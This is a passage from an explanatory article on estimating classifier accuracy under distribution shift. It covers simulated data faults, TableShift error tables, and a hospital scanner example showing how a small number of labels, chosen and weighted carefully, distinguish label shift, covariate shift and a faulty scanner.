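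They tested this on data with real differences between populations or periods, to which they added simulated faults. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. The first row averages over twelve prediction tasks from a benchmark called TableShift, and the other rows concern subscribers to a music service and borrowers:

| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Reproduce the population change only | Reproduce the fault only | Reproduce both |
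|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Subscribers, missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Subscribers, out-of-date activity | 12.6 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Borrowers, missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Borrowers, changed calculations | 8.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in every row, but it was not always best for other measures. For the borrowers' F1 score with missing values, assuming no change gave an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for reproducing both changes.

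The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. The analyst runs the test with and without the fault, keeping the population change in both runs. For subscribers with missing values, the average error of this estimate was 0.9 points of accuracy, compared with 1.6 when the analyst ignored the population change. In a twelve-week demonstration, a join failed for many customers but was hardly worth repairing, while a changed payment code did much more damage. In another week, restoring an out-of-date activity record would have slightly lowered the F1 score.

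These results assume that someone has correctly identified each fault. When the researchers introduced four faults at once and reproduced only some of them, the errors grew with the number they left out. The demonstration also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Reweighting on the unaffected columns cannot reproduce a change in how customers with the same recorded values behave.

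### What a few labels add

All of these estimates depend on assumptions that the unlabelled batch cannot confirm, but a small number of labels often can. Another million unlabelled flags would not show which kind of shift occurred. If the hospital instead checks whether 100 randomly chosen flagged patients are ill, it should find about 77 ill under label shift, 47 under covariate shift or 26 with the faulty scanner. The standard deviation of each count is at most 5, so the closest two are more than four standard deviations apart.

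The hospital can also use labels to measure accuracy directly, without assuming anything about the shift. Suppose it checks a random 100 flagged patients and a random 100 unflagged ones. With the faulty scanner, it would find that about 26% of the flags and 97% of the non-flags are correct. Weighting these by the shares of flagged and unflagged patients gives an estimated accuracy of 0.31 × 0.26 + 0.69 × 0.97 = 75%, with a 95% margin of about ±3.5 points. Checking 200 patients drawn at random from the whole batch would give a margin of ±6 points.

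The result may fit none of the explanations. If 60 of the 100 flagged patients were ill, that would be well above the 47 expected under covariate shift and well below the 77 expected under label shift. Perhaps the disease has become more common and the scanner has also changed. The direct estimate of accuracy remains valid, even though the hospital lacks a good description of the shift.

### Choosing which cases to label

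A label is most useful where the rival models predict different answers. Labels from unflagged patients do little to distinguish covariate shift from the faulty scanner, because 2.4% of these patients are ill under covariate shift and 2.9% under the faulty scanner. Separating the two rates by four standard deviations would take about 19,000 labels, compared with about 90 for flagged patients.

With the full X-ray scores, the analyst can choose more precisely. The table shows the probability that a patient with a given score is ill:

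| Score | Covariate shift | Label shift | Faulty scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.8 | 35% | 67% | 22% |
| 3 | 87% | 96% | 32% |

Which patients are best to check depends on which explanations are still in doubt. Patients with a score near 1.8 are best for separating label shift from covariate shift, because their images are ambiguous and the assumed prevalence matters most. Patients with a score of 3 are much better for detecting the faulty scanner. Out of ten such patients, about nine would be ill under covariate shift, but only about three would be ill if the scanner were faulty. Patients with a score of 0 are almost useless for either purpose.

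The same reasoning applies to hidden subgroups. In the earlier example with two patient groups, label shift and subgroup shift both gave a 74% probability of illness for record x, so checking patients with that record could not show which shift had occurred. Patients with record x′ would be more useful to check, because their probability of illness was 89% under label shift and 79% under subgroup shift.

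Cases chosen this way do not represent the batch. If the hospital checked only patients with scores near 1.8, the classifier would look much worse than it is, because those are the patients it is most likely to misclassify. To estimate accuracy from the same labels, the analyst has to give every patient a nonzero probability of selection, record it, and weight each checked patient by the inverse of that probability.
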